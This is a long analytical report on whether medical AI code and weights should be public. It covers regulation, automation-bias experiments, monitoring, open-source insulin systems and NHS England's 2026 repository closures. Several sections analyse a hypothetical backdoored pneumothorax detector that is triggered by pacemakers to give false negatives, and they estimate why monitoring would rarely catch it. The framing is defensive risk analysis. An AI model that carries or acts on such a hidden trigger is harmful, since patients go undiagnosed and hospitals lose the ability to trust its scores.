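The main US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. The FDA counts even a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet. A commercial pneumothorax detector on a hospital network would almost certainly qualify.

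The duties fall on whoever applies to the FDA to market the device. The applicant must:

- submit a plan for finding and handling security flaws after the product is on sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security
- provide a list of software components, including open-source ones
- issue fixes on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks

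The section of the law doesn't mention signatures or start-up checks. They appear in the FDA's guidance of 3 February 2026, which is not binding, so a manufacturer may meet the law in another way. The guidance still matters because the FDA can reject a product whose security it finds inadequate. One example in the guidance is a nursing-station alarm that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. The FDA would probably refuse to clear the alarm if the manufacturer's data didn't resolve the concern.

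### What EU law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the protection their products need against unauthorised access. It doesn't prescribe digital signatures.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must also guard against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and misleading inputs. A medical AI product generally counts as high-risk under the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software.

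These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, and the law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in medical devices. The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection, so Article 15 may add less than its wording suggests.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that the regulation clarifies a grace period for existing systems. A detector already on the market when the AI Act's duties begin may be exempt from them until its design changes significantly.

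### Who is responsible after a change

A vendor that changes its own cleared detector remains responsible for it. If the change requires a new FDA filing, section 524B applies again. The FDA asks for less security paperwork when a change is unlikely to affect security, and its examples include a changed algorithm with the same software structure and connections. New weights for the same network would probably fit that description, although they could contain a backdoor.

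US device rules treat a hospital as a remanufacturer, with a manufacturer's obligations, if it significantly changes the performance, safety specifications or intended use of a vendor's finished detector. Retraining the network on local X-rays could well count as such a change, but choosing a threshold within the range the vendor allows probably would not.

The EU has similar rules. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a person who changes a product in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Under the AI Act, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and must meet Article 15.

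In the US, many models aren't subject to section 524B, because it applies only to someone who files one of the listed marketing applications. A hospital that builds a detector for its own patients and files no application has no duties under that section, though it may have been required to file one. Applications to test an experimental device on patients aren't on the list, but the FDA's guidance recommends some security documents for them.

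In the EU, a hospital may make and use its own device without the usual outside assessment only if it has a quality management system, keeps the device within its own organisation and justifies why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The basic safety requirements still apply, including those on information security. But because no outside body assesses the device, it probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, in which case Article 15 wouldn't apply.

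The AI Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. Research code that its makers don't intend for patient care generally falls outside the device rules too, so a university can publish its detector without signing the code. A hospital that puts the code into use is then responsible for checking it, often with no vendor to sign it or regulator to require a signature.

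## Whether clinicians would act on altered output

An altered pneumothorax detector that passes every check can harm a patient only if its output changes the patient's care. If radiologists ignored the score whenever it disagreed with their own reading of the X-ray, the attack would not affect care.

Researchers test whether clinicians would act on altered output by showing them recorded or invented cases with deliberately wrong AI advice, because running a sabotaged model on real patients would be unethical.

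### Experiments with wrong advice

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) asked clinicians to diagnose hospital patients from case descriptions. The survey covered 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist. Compared with no AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a normal model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions. A systematic bias is a reasonable proxy for a natural trigger because both can make a model wrong about one kind of patient.

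In the same year, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade on a standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested grade supposedly from a new AI product. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) explains that the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Some of that gap may be due to the help that right suggestions gave, so it probably overstates the harm from wrong ones.

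A chest X-ray experiment is closer to the pneumothorax detector case. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide which patients needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI the first time. In the other sessions, they saw "normal" or "abnormal" labels from a fictitious AI program, which called four of the cancers normal. The radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% of the time with the false label, depending on how the researchers presented it. The analysis included only five radiologists, so each estimate rests on 20 readings.

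Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. (Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily.) Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

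In one trial, doctors who received only unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, scores on them fell by about 23 points, twice the overall difference. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how well the doctors would have done alone.

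Wrong advice therefore changes many decisions, but far from all of them. Two of the experiments, Bernstein and colleagues' study and another that Sánchez also describes, allow a rough estimate of C, the chance that clinicians act on a false output. In the second, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. Working alone, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39% when they used it. A false all-clear made readers miss about 18% to 31% of the cancers they would otherwise have caught in the first study, and about 45% in the second. The invented example of added risk used 50%, slightly above this range.

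### Experience, explanations and warnings

Experience helped in most of the experiments, but by very different amounts. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The table compares the trainees' choices of next step with the grades from Dratsch and colleagues' mammograms.

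| Experiment | Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

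The advanced trainees were nearly immune, probably in part because of the task. They read a description of the findings instead of searching an image, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that very experienced readers of real brain scans also resisted false AI findings of aneurysms, while inexperienced readers did not. But that study had only nine readers, and it tested false positives. An attacker who wants patients to go untreated would produce false negatives, which misled even the NHS's professional readers.

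According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians' accuracy in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not recover even when explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly reports that when a language model gave doctors a biased answer, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse, although they tended to rate the model's answer poorly. Showing them the model's reasoning made no difference.

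Tampering makes a model's explanations even less dependable, because the same software produces both the explanations and the output. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* that altered language models can give plausible reasons for harmful advice.

Warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors saw ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw neither, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

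This method could detect tampering because the other models are unlikely to contain the same backdoor. A hospital could run a second pneumothorax detector from a different developer and flag cases where the two disagree. However, Lockfisch and colleagues showed that untampered models often disagree about individual patients, so most of the warnings would not be caused by an attack.

### How an attacker's errors would differ

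None of these experiments used an altered model, but radiologists would react to one in much the same way, because they can't tell whether a score of 0.02 comes from tampering or an ordinary mistake. Tampering would, however, change how often errors occur and which patients they affect.

Wrong advice was common in the experiments, accompanying 12 of the 50 mammograms, 12 of the 90 chest X-rays and three of the six written cases. An attacker could make a detector fail on only one patient in a thousand, and after months of reliable scores a radiologist would have less reason to doubt the wrong one. Long use may also make clinicians less vigilant. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain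 the drop, but if AI use caused it, short experiments understate how much clinicians would come to rely on a model.

Some of the errors were also easy to notice. The trainees in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study rated their confidence in the AI's estimate at a median of 4 out of 5 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong. An attacker would prefer errors that look like ordinary mistakes, such as low scores for small collapsed lungs. These would often do less harm than more obvious errors, because a small collapsed lung is generally less dangerous than a large one. A radiologist is also more likely to see a large one, whatever the score.

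In other ways, the experiments probably exaggerate the danger. The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study saw a single frontal view with no medical history, and knew that their readings would not affect a patient's care. In a hospital, the emergency doctor may look at the X-ray too, and a patient who gets worse will probably have another X-ray. These safeguards could catch many of the misses that are counted as final in an experiment.

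### One missed collapsed lung with a second reader

Suppose an emergency patient has a collapsed lung and a pacemaker, and the attacker chose pacemakers as the trigger. The altered detector gives her X-ray a score of 0.02.

The safest arrangement is for a radiologist to read the X-ray before seeing the score. If the radiologist has found the collapsed lung, the low score only creates a disagreement, which a colleague may have to settle. If the radiologist has overlooked it, the altered detector misses a mistake that a working one might have caught, but the patient is no worse off than in a hospital without the software.

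The risk is greater if the radiologist sees the score first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied four radiologists who reviewed mammograms after a first reading by an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them whether an AI or a radiologist had done the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

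The radiologists' extra scepticism is encouraging, but it mostly led them to reject the AI's false alarms. Missed cancers were harder to correct. In the 52 cases where the first reader, human or AI, missed a cancer, the second reader found it 20 times. At that rate, the patient with the pacemaker would be more likely than not to go home with an undiagnosed collapsed lung. Her chances are probably better, because a cancer that a first reader misses is often hard to see, while a backdoor can make the AI miss an obvious collapsed lung.

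Hospitals may also adopt AI so that fewer people need to look at each image. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women while reducing the reading workload by 44%. If the model in such a system were altered, fewer people would have a chance to notice the error.

### The same patient in a triage queue

If the detector only sorts the queue, the low score has an effect whether or not anyone believes it. The patient's X-ray stays behind the ones the software marks as urgent, and no one knows that it should have moved up.

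*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated a chest X-ray queue with data from a university hospital in Hamburg. When radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival, those showing a collapsed lung waited 80 minutes on average for a report. When AI moved urgent cases forward, the average fell to 36 minutes. But the AI missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and their longest wait rose from about 15 hours to almost 20.

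If the software classed the X-ray of the patient with the pacemaker as normal, she could expect to wait about 114 minutes, the average for X-rays with no abnormality in the sorted queue. That is 78 minutes longer than the average patient with a collapsed lung would wait, but only 34 minutes longer than she would wait if the hospital had no software. The Hamburg simulation sorted X-rays by eight kinds of finding. A detector for collapsed lungs alone, with the same error rates, would move only about 8% of X-rays to the front, so she would wait little longer than without the software.

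The harm from a suppressed flag depends heavily on how long X-rays wait to be read. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes a system that ran in the background and looked for unexpected collapsed lungs. It flagged them a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the patient's doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. Suppressing a flag there would typically delay the warning by less than half an hour.

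X-rays that family doctors request can wait much longer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at five NHS trusts in which AI sorting cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. This made no significant difference to how soon patients with lung cancer got a diagnosis, which took more than six weeks either way. But a 13-hour delay could be dangerous for someone whose collapsed lung is getting worse.

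In one version of the Hamburg simulation, any X-ray that had waited too long moved to the front regardless of its score. This rule reduced the longest wait for a collapsed lung from almost 20 hours to about 16, while the average wait rose by only three minutes. It would also limit the damage from tampering, provided the attacker couldn't change it.

Once a radiologist opens the X-ray, the remaining risk is the same as with a second reader. If the screen shows the low score, that score may lead the radiologist to miss the collapsed lung.

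### Systems that act by themselves

Some software gives patients results that no clinician has reviewed. Sánchez describes an AI system that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's review. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of cases. An altered copy that missed the damage in a chosen group of patients could send them home untreated, and no clinician would have a chance to catch the error.

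Insulin dosing is more dangerous because an overdose can cause harm within hours. In some systems, such as the tool in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the AI suggests a dose and a clinician decides, so the experiments on wrong advice are relevant. When a program controls the pump directly, C is effectively 1, because the pump delivers whatever dose the program calculates. The remaining protections are dose limits, blood-sugar alarms and the patient's own attention. Dose limits enforced by the altered program would be of little use, so a separate part of the pump should enforce them.

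### Monitoring after installation

A hospital that monitors its models in use might notice an attack that clinicians miss. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed US hospitals about models that work with their electronic health records. Of the hospitals that used such models in 2024, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of them after installation, and 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital did. Half of these hospitals used at least some models they had developed themselves, so they can't leave monitoring entirely to vendors.

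The survey doesn't show how thorough the monitoring was. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated after deployment. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* says that most hospitals that monitor their models don't check continuously for changes in performance. (It also says that only 58.1% of hospitals monitor at all, but this appears to be the survey's figure for hospitals that monitor "all or most" of their models.) These claims are compatible with the survey if many hospitals count an occasional check as monitoring.

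Careful evaluation can detect a change that affects everyone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 NHS sites tried Google's mammography AI, the new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the system needed a new threshold. But even large failures can go unnoticed. Hundreds of US hospitals installed Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, an outside study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. This makes Harish and colleagues' expectation that monitoring should flag an attack immediately look optimistic.

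A targeted change is much harder to notice. Suppose a pneumothorax detector normally raises 400 alerts a month, and an attacker makes it ignore the 2% of patients who have a certain pacemaker. It would then raise about 392, but chance alone typically moves a monthly count of that size by about 20 in either direction. Over a year, the total would fall by about 96, which is not far above the typical chance variation of about 70.

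Comparing the detector's output with what later happened to each patient works better, especially if the hospital does this separately for different groups. Harish and colleagues give an example from NYU Langone, where a model predicted which patients would die within two months. A check against outcomes showed that some lung cancer patients were living longer than predicted, because a new drug had come into use after the model was trained.

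A single hospital may see too few collapsed lungs in patients with the chosen pacemaker to notice that the system is missing them. In the study of background flagging, the researchers searched 97,651 radiology reports and found 33 collapsed lungs that met the system's criteria. The system had missed nine of them, even though no one had tampered with it. If 2% of such patients had the pacemaker, the expected number among the 33 would be less than one. An attack this rare would also harm few patients at any one hospital, and hospitals would have to pool their records to detect it.

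Comparing the scores with radiologists' reports also won't reveal cases where the radiologist accepted the false score. A finding missed by both the AI and the radiologist can go undetected for months. In Woznitza and colleagues' trial, patients whose lung cancer neither had suspected waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. Some of those cancers may have been too small to see at first. A missed collapsed lung would usually be found sooner, because the patient would return with worse symptoms, but the hospital would have to trace that return visit back to the original score.

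Hospitals have some outside encouragement to monitor their AI tools. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI that includes monitoring, according to HIT Consultant.

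## What is lost when code is withheld

Although an altered copy might sometimes get past every safeguard, a developer has good reason to withhold code only if that prevents more harm than it causes. When code is public, outsiders can check a model's results, look for errors and bias, and adapt the model to their own patients. They may also pay less for the model, and can keep it running after the supplier leaves. Harish and colleagues argue for most of these benefits without measuring them, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

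### Finding errors and bias

Published code can expose mistakes that don't show in the paper describing a model. A common one is data leakage, in which information from the test cases gets into the training data. For example, if X-rays of the same patient are in both sets, a model can do well on the test partly by recognising the patient, and it will do worse at a new hospital. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) cites studies that found leakage in published models for predicting premature birth and detecting Covid-19. The leakage had made the models look more accurate than they were.

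Outsiders can also test the finished model on new patients, but only if they have the weights as well as the code. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of such tests in which nearly half of the deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) did at least modestly worse on outside data.

The evidence on bias is less clear, because outsiders have found serious faults in closed software too. Harish and colleagues cite a study that found racial bias in a proprietary algorithm used to manage the health of populations. Outside researchers also showed how many sepsis cases Epic's commercial model missed. For this kind of study, researchers mainly need the model's output and records of patients' outcomes.

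Harish and colleagues complain that such discoveries often come well after hospitals have adopted the software. With a public model, a hospital could run the test before installing it. That would probably reveal some faults sooner, but nobody seems to have measured how much sooner.

### Adapting a model to local patients

Models often do worse in a new setting, but a hospital that has the code and weights can retrain them. The pneumothorax detector on Harish and colleagues' list of shared models comes from a paper in which researchers retrained an open-source detector to improve its performance.

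*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outlined the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, in eye scans. Its developer had trained it on healthy eyes, and it made large errors in eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In one scan it marked a diseased area as choroid. After the researchers retrained it on labelled scans of diseased eyes, its outline of the choroid in that scan was close to the one a person had drawn.

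The other model had been trained on scans from one manufacturer's scanner and did badly on scans from other devices until the researchers retrained it. These examples come from ongoing work, so they don't show how often retraining succeeds. The choroid model also came from a collaborator, and sharing the code privately would have been enough.

Adapting a model to a hospital could bring a small improvement in everyday care that outweighs the added risk of a rare attack. Suppose a hospital sees 200 collapsed lungs a year and the university's detector catches 80% of them. If retraining raises that to 85%, the detector flags 10 more patients a year. If one in 100 of those patients would otherwise have come to harm, retraining prevents 0.1 cases of harm a year, compared with 0.01 in the earlier example of added risk. Both sets of figures are invented. Not all of the benefit depends on publication,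 since a vendor could retrain a closed model for the hospital.

### Cost and continued use

Harish and colleagues expect open models to cost less and to put pressure on the prices of commercial ones, much as generic drugs do. They base this on the history of other software and give no prices for clinical models. Even if the code were free, a hospital would still have to pay for the surrounding system.

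Publishing a model's code may reduce the money available for testing it. Patents protect models weakly, so companies rely mainly on secrecy to keep competitors from copying their models. Harish and colleagues accept that developers who can't charge a premium will find it harder to pay for large trials on patients. This seems the best commercial argument for withholding a model, because patients benefit from those trials too. It is less convincing for a university that has already paid for the research with public money.

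Continued use is the least documented benefit of releasing code. If a vendor shuts down or drops a product, a hospital with the code, the weights and a suitable licence can pay someone else to maintain it. Without them, the hospital can only run an ageing version or switch to another product. Ong and colleagues' second model is the closest example, because its developers first trained it almost ten years ago and it became useful on other scanners after retraining. There seems to be no study of hospitals that kept using a clinical AI model after its supplier stopped supporting it.

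### The dispute over Google's breast-screening model

In early 2020, Scott Mayer McKinney and other Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their model for reading mammograms outperformed radiologists in certain settings. They didn't release the code, which they said depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware.

That October, the journal published *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, a response in which Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected that other scientists could not verify the results or build on them without the code and fuller details. The model combined three networks, and for two of them the original paper didn't give the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. It also left out the settings for the random changes made to the training images. Both can affect how well the finished model works.

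Haibe-Kains and colleagues wrote that Google's paper, as published, amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology". They accepted that patient data might have to stay private, but argued that this did not excuse withholding the code. Google could have published the code with a few artificial images to show how it worked, they argued, even if nobody else could run it as it stood. If the real images had to stay private, Google could still have released the model's predictions with the correct answers so that others could repeat the statistics.

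In their reply, McKinney and colleagues supplied the missing settings, so the criticism improved the public record. They still declined to release the rest of the code or the trained model.

| Reason for withholding | What it applies to | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the unpublished code handles data and runs training on Google's computers, so it is of little use to others | Code | Practical |
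| People might misuse a medical device that no regulator has reviewed | Trained model | Safety |
| The law on liability is unsettled, which may put patients, providers and developers at risk | Trained model | Legal |
| Medical technology has to be commercially sustainable | Trained model | Commercial |
| Attackers might use the weights to learn about the training data | Trained model | Security |

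The only security reason concerns the privacy of the patients whose mammograms trained the model. It applies to the weights and does not support withholding the source code. The misuse McKinney and colleagues had in mind was the release of a medical device without proper oversight, which can harm patients even if everyone involved means well. They did not mention altered copies.

The reply's case for withholding the model is stronger than its case for withholding the code, because outsiders can't judge the scientific value of code they haven't seen. Its liability argument is also uncertain, since Harish and colleagues think courts are fairly unlikely to hold open-source developers responsible often. Everyone who wrote the reply disclosed that they worked for Google and owned its stock.

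But the code alone would not have let others reproduce the whole study. Researchers could apply to use the British mammograms, and one outside group had already published results from them. The American mammograms belonged to a hospital system, and Google had no right to share them.

### How much researchers share

Lee and colleagues examined 268 papers from five leading radiology journals that presented AI models in 2022. They counted a model as available if a reader could apply it to new patients. For deep learning, this normally meant access to both the weights and the code to run them.

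By that standard, 39.9% of the papers shared their models. Traditional statistical models, which often fit in a short formula, raised the average because 73.3% of them were available, compared with 11.5% of the deep-learning models (13 of 113). None of the 17 deep-learning papers on X-rays and mammograms shared a usable model. Even these figures may be too high, because Lee and colleagues did not check that the shared code ran without errors.

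One of the five journals, *Radiology*, required authors to disclose their code. Of its 21 deep-learning papers, 14 (66.7%) shared code, but only two (9.5%) shared the model. The rule probably increased code sharing, since only 22.1% of deep-learning papers across all five journals provided training code, but the other seven *Radiology* papers didn't comply. None of the journals required authors to share the model, and few did.

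Wu and colleagues reviewed 2,610 papers from 2018 to 2024 across health AI more widely. They found that 74% either relied on private data or did not share code. That figure combines two problems, so it doesn't measure how many authors withheld code. Among the papers from PubMed, a large index of medical research, fewer than 20% linked to a code repository, and the share barely changed over the period. Wu and colleagues used an automatic search for names such as GitHub, which gave the right answer for 87% of the 30 papers they checked by hand.

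Shared code isn't always usable. Lee and colleagues cite a study of 218 radiology AI papers in which 34% shared code, but only 11% shared code that others could use to replicate the work.

Most published research on medical deep learning does not include a finished model that an attacker could alter or that other hospitals could test or adapt. Patients are therefore already missing many of the benefits of openness.

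### Why researchers don't share

Celi, Citi and colleagues (2019), in *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine*, list what they consider familiar excuses for withholding code. Researchers worry that people will find bugs, that the code is untidy, or that helping users will take too much time. Celi and colleagues think the effort of sharing outweighs the reward.

Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers may withhold code because of commercial interests, medical device rules, data protection and the risk that someone could use a trained model to identify patients. Wu and colleagues also point to proprietary algorithms. Neither Google's reply nor any of the three papers lists tampering as a reason. However, none of them draws on a large survey of authors' motives, so some researchers may worry about tampering without saying so in print. These sources also concern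 decisions not to publish code in the first place, whereas NHS England withdrew code in 2026 that was already public.

If effort is the main obstacle, rules and rewards should help. Celi and colleagues required code for their collection and did not accept intellectual property as an excuse. They received over 100 submissions, and every paper they had accepted by the time they wrote linked to its code, though researchers who objected to the rule may not have submitted. Lee and colleagues warn that stricter rules could lead some commercial developers to avoid peer-reviewed journals and post their papers online instead.

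Sharing may also help a researcher's career. Wu and colleagues found that papers with both public data and shared code received 110% more citations on average than papers with neither. This may be partly because stronger research groups are more likely to share.

### Insulin software that patients build themselves

The closest thing to a long record of public, user-modified code in patient care comes from type 1 diabetes. People with this condition need to take insulin, and too much can cause seizures or death. Since 2015, some have used free programs that read a glucose sensor, predict blood sugar levels and adjust an insulin pump. Many users assemble the system themselves, and anyone can change the code.

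*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in which 44 people used a system based on one of these programs, AndroidAPS, and 53 used a pump and a glucose sensor without it. After 24 weeks, the AndroidAPS group spent 14 percentage points more time in the target blood-sugar range than the other group, or about 3 hours 21 minutes more a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

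The trial was too small to rule out rare harm. Forty-four people over 24 weeks add up to about 20 years of use. By the rule of thumb used earlier for testing models, even if no events occur in 20 years of use, the true rate could still be as high as about 15 per 100 users a year. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a second trial that also raised no safety concerns, but it had only 20 participants and lasted four weeks.

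A larger study, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021), followed 558 people who had just started using Loop, a program for the iPhone. It recorded 18.7 cases of severe low blood sugar per 100 person-years, compared with 181 in the three months before the study. The size of that drop is doubtful because the earlier figure came from participants' memories, while the researchers reviewed each later report. Some people may also have started using Loop because they had just had a bad few months.

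Burnside and colleagues' trial could not compare the safety of open and closed software, because the comparison group had no automated system. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, compared 143 young Canadians who used open-source systems with 55 who used a commercial one. The two groups had similar blood sugar over 18 months. One person in each group had severe low blood sugar, and nobody had ketoacidosis. But the patients were not randomly assigned to the systems, and by the end the researchers had time-in-range data for only 30 of the open-source users.

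The best-known injury occurred when one person combined an illegally marketed glucose sensor with an unauthorised dosing system, an untested combination, and received an overdose that needed medical attention. The FDA then warned patients about unauthorised systems. Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019) reports that the overdose was accidental and that the patient survived. McKinney and colleagues feared this kind of harm from a device no regulator had reviewed.

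Insulin systems do have security problems, but the clearest ones are outside the public code. The open-source system Loop was possible because some Medtronic pumps accepted unsecured remote commands, and it originally worked only with those pumps. *Open source automated insulin delivery* notes that some users still depended on old, unsupported pumps with known vulnerabilities. Open software had kept these vulnerable pumps useful. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* reports that, in a laboratory test with a simulated patient, false glucose sensor readings made an open-source controller deliver more insulin without any change to its code.

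Someone could still distribute an altered copy. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* lists corrupt app downloads as a possible way into phone-based systems. None of these studies reports a case, but they weren't designed to look for one, and low blood sugar from an overdose caused by tampering could easily be mistaken for an ordinary episode.

This record is encouraging about letting people run and modify public medical code, but it applies only partly to the pneumothorax detector. Loop calculates doses from settings the user can read, such as how much insulin a given amount of carbohydrate requires, while the detector depends on millions of weights. People with diabetes can see their blood sugar within minutes, but a radiologist may never learn that the software missed a collapsed lung. Loop users were also unusually well placed to manage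 the risks. In Lum and colleagues' study, 70% of those who reported their income had household incomes of at least $100,000. An attacker who alters one person's copy of Loop can affect only that patient, while one who alters a hospital's detector could affect thousands.

### Partial and controlled release

Developers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares four intermediate choices.

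| Choice | What it keeps | What it prevents or hinders | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without weights | Outsiders can read the method and train their own model | Altering the real model or testing misleading images on a private copy | Tests of the real model |
| Access on application | Approved groups can test and adapt the model | Anonymous copying | Checks by anyone without approval |
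| Review by a trusted third party | Independent checks of the developer's claims | Public copying of the code and weights | Local adaptation and a wide range of reviewers |
| Delayed release | All the benefits, but later | Copying during the delay | Public checks in the first years of use |

Most deep-learning authors in *Radiology* published code without weights. This lets readers look for leakage and other mistakes. Withholding the weights better protects the patients in the training data and keeps attackers from starting with the real model, although they could still distribute poisoned training code. But Zech and colleagues found that retraining doesn't reproduce a model's scores, so outsiders without the weights can't check the model a hospital uses.

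Access on application allows that check, provided the developer grants access. The British mammogram collection shows that this can work, but Celi and colleagues say that promises to provide code and data on request are typically misleading. When Lee and colleagues asked one research group for a model it had offered on request, the group responded helpfully but required a sharing agreement with limits on use. Such an agreement gives the developer a record of who has the weights, but it can't stop a recipient from leaking them, and a developer could turn down critics. If the developer digitally signs its releases, a hospital can at least confirm that its copy is genuine.

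If a trusted third party checks the model, the developer can keep both the code and the weights private. Haibe-Kains and colleagues proposed that highly trained independent investigators check the analysis when data can't be public. Harish and colleagues suggested shared test facilities with regularly updated patient data, perhaps run by the FDA. Such tests could show whether a model works at different hospitals, but they would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. A reviewer who kept a copy of the code and weights could also release it to hospitals if the supplier closed, so they could keep using the model.

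Lee and colleagues suggest a web demonstration as another way to let outsiders try a closed model. One company published a demo page for its software that measures Covid-19 damage on lung scans. A demo is convenient for a quick test, but hospitals may not be allowed to upload patients' images, and attackers can submit images too.

A delay makes most sense when the developer is waiting for something specific. McKinney and colleagues called open sharing of their model premature, and waiting for a regulator to review it would answer their concern about unapproved use. Waiting does little to prevent tampering, because an attacker can alter the model just as easily after a late release. A delay could also help intruders who look for ordinary flaws, because they would start with the backlog of bugs that Anderson's model describes, in code that hospitals were already running.

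## NHS England's withdrawal of public code in 2026

In 2026 NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, began withdrawing code it had published. It feared that attackers would use AI to find flaws in the code and break into live services. The decision is the closest there is to a real test of closing health code for security. It provides little evidence about the danger of altered models, because nobody seems to have raised that danger and most of the code was unrelated to clinical AI.

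### The order to close repositories

On 29 April NHS England sent staff an internal guidance note. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes the note's main rule, that from 11 May "all source code repositories must be private by default". A team could keep a repository public only if it had an exceptional need and the Engineering Board approved. Teams had until 6 May to declare that they needed an exemption.

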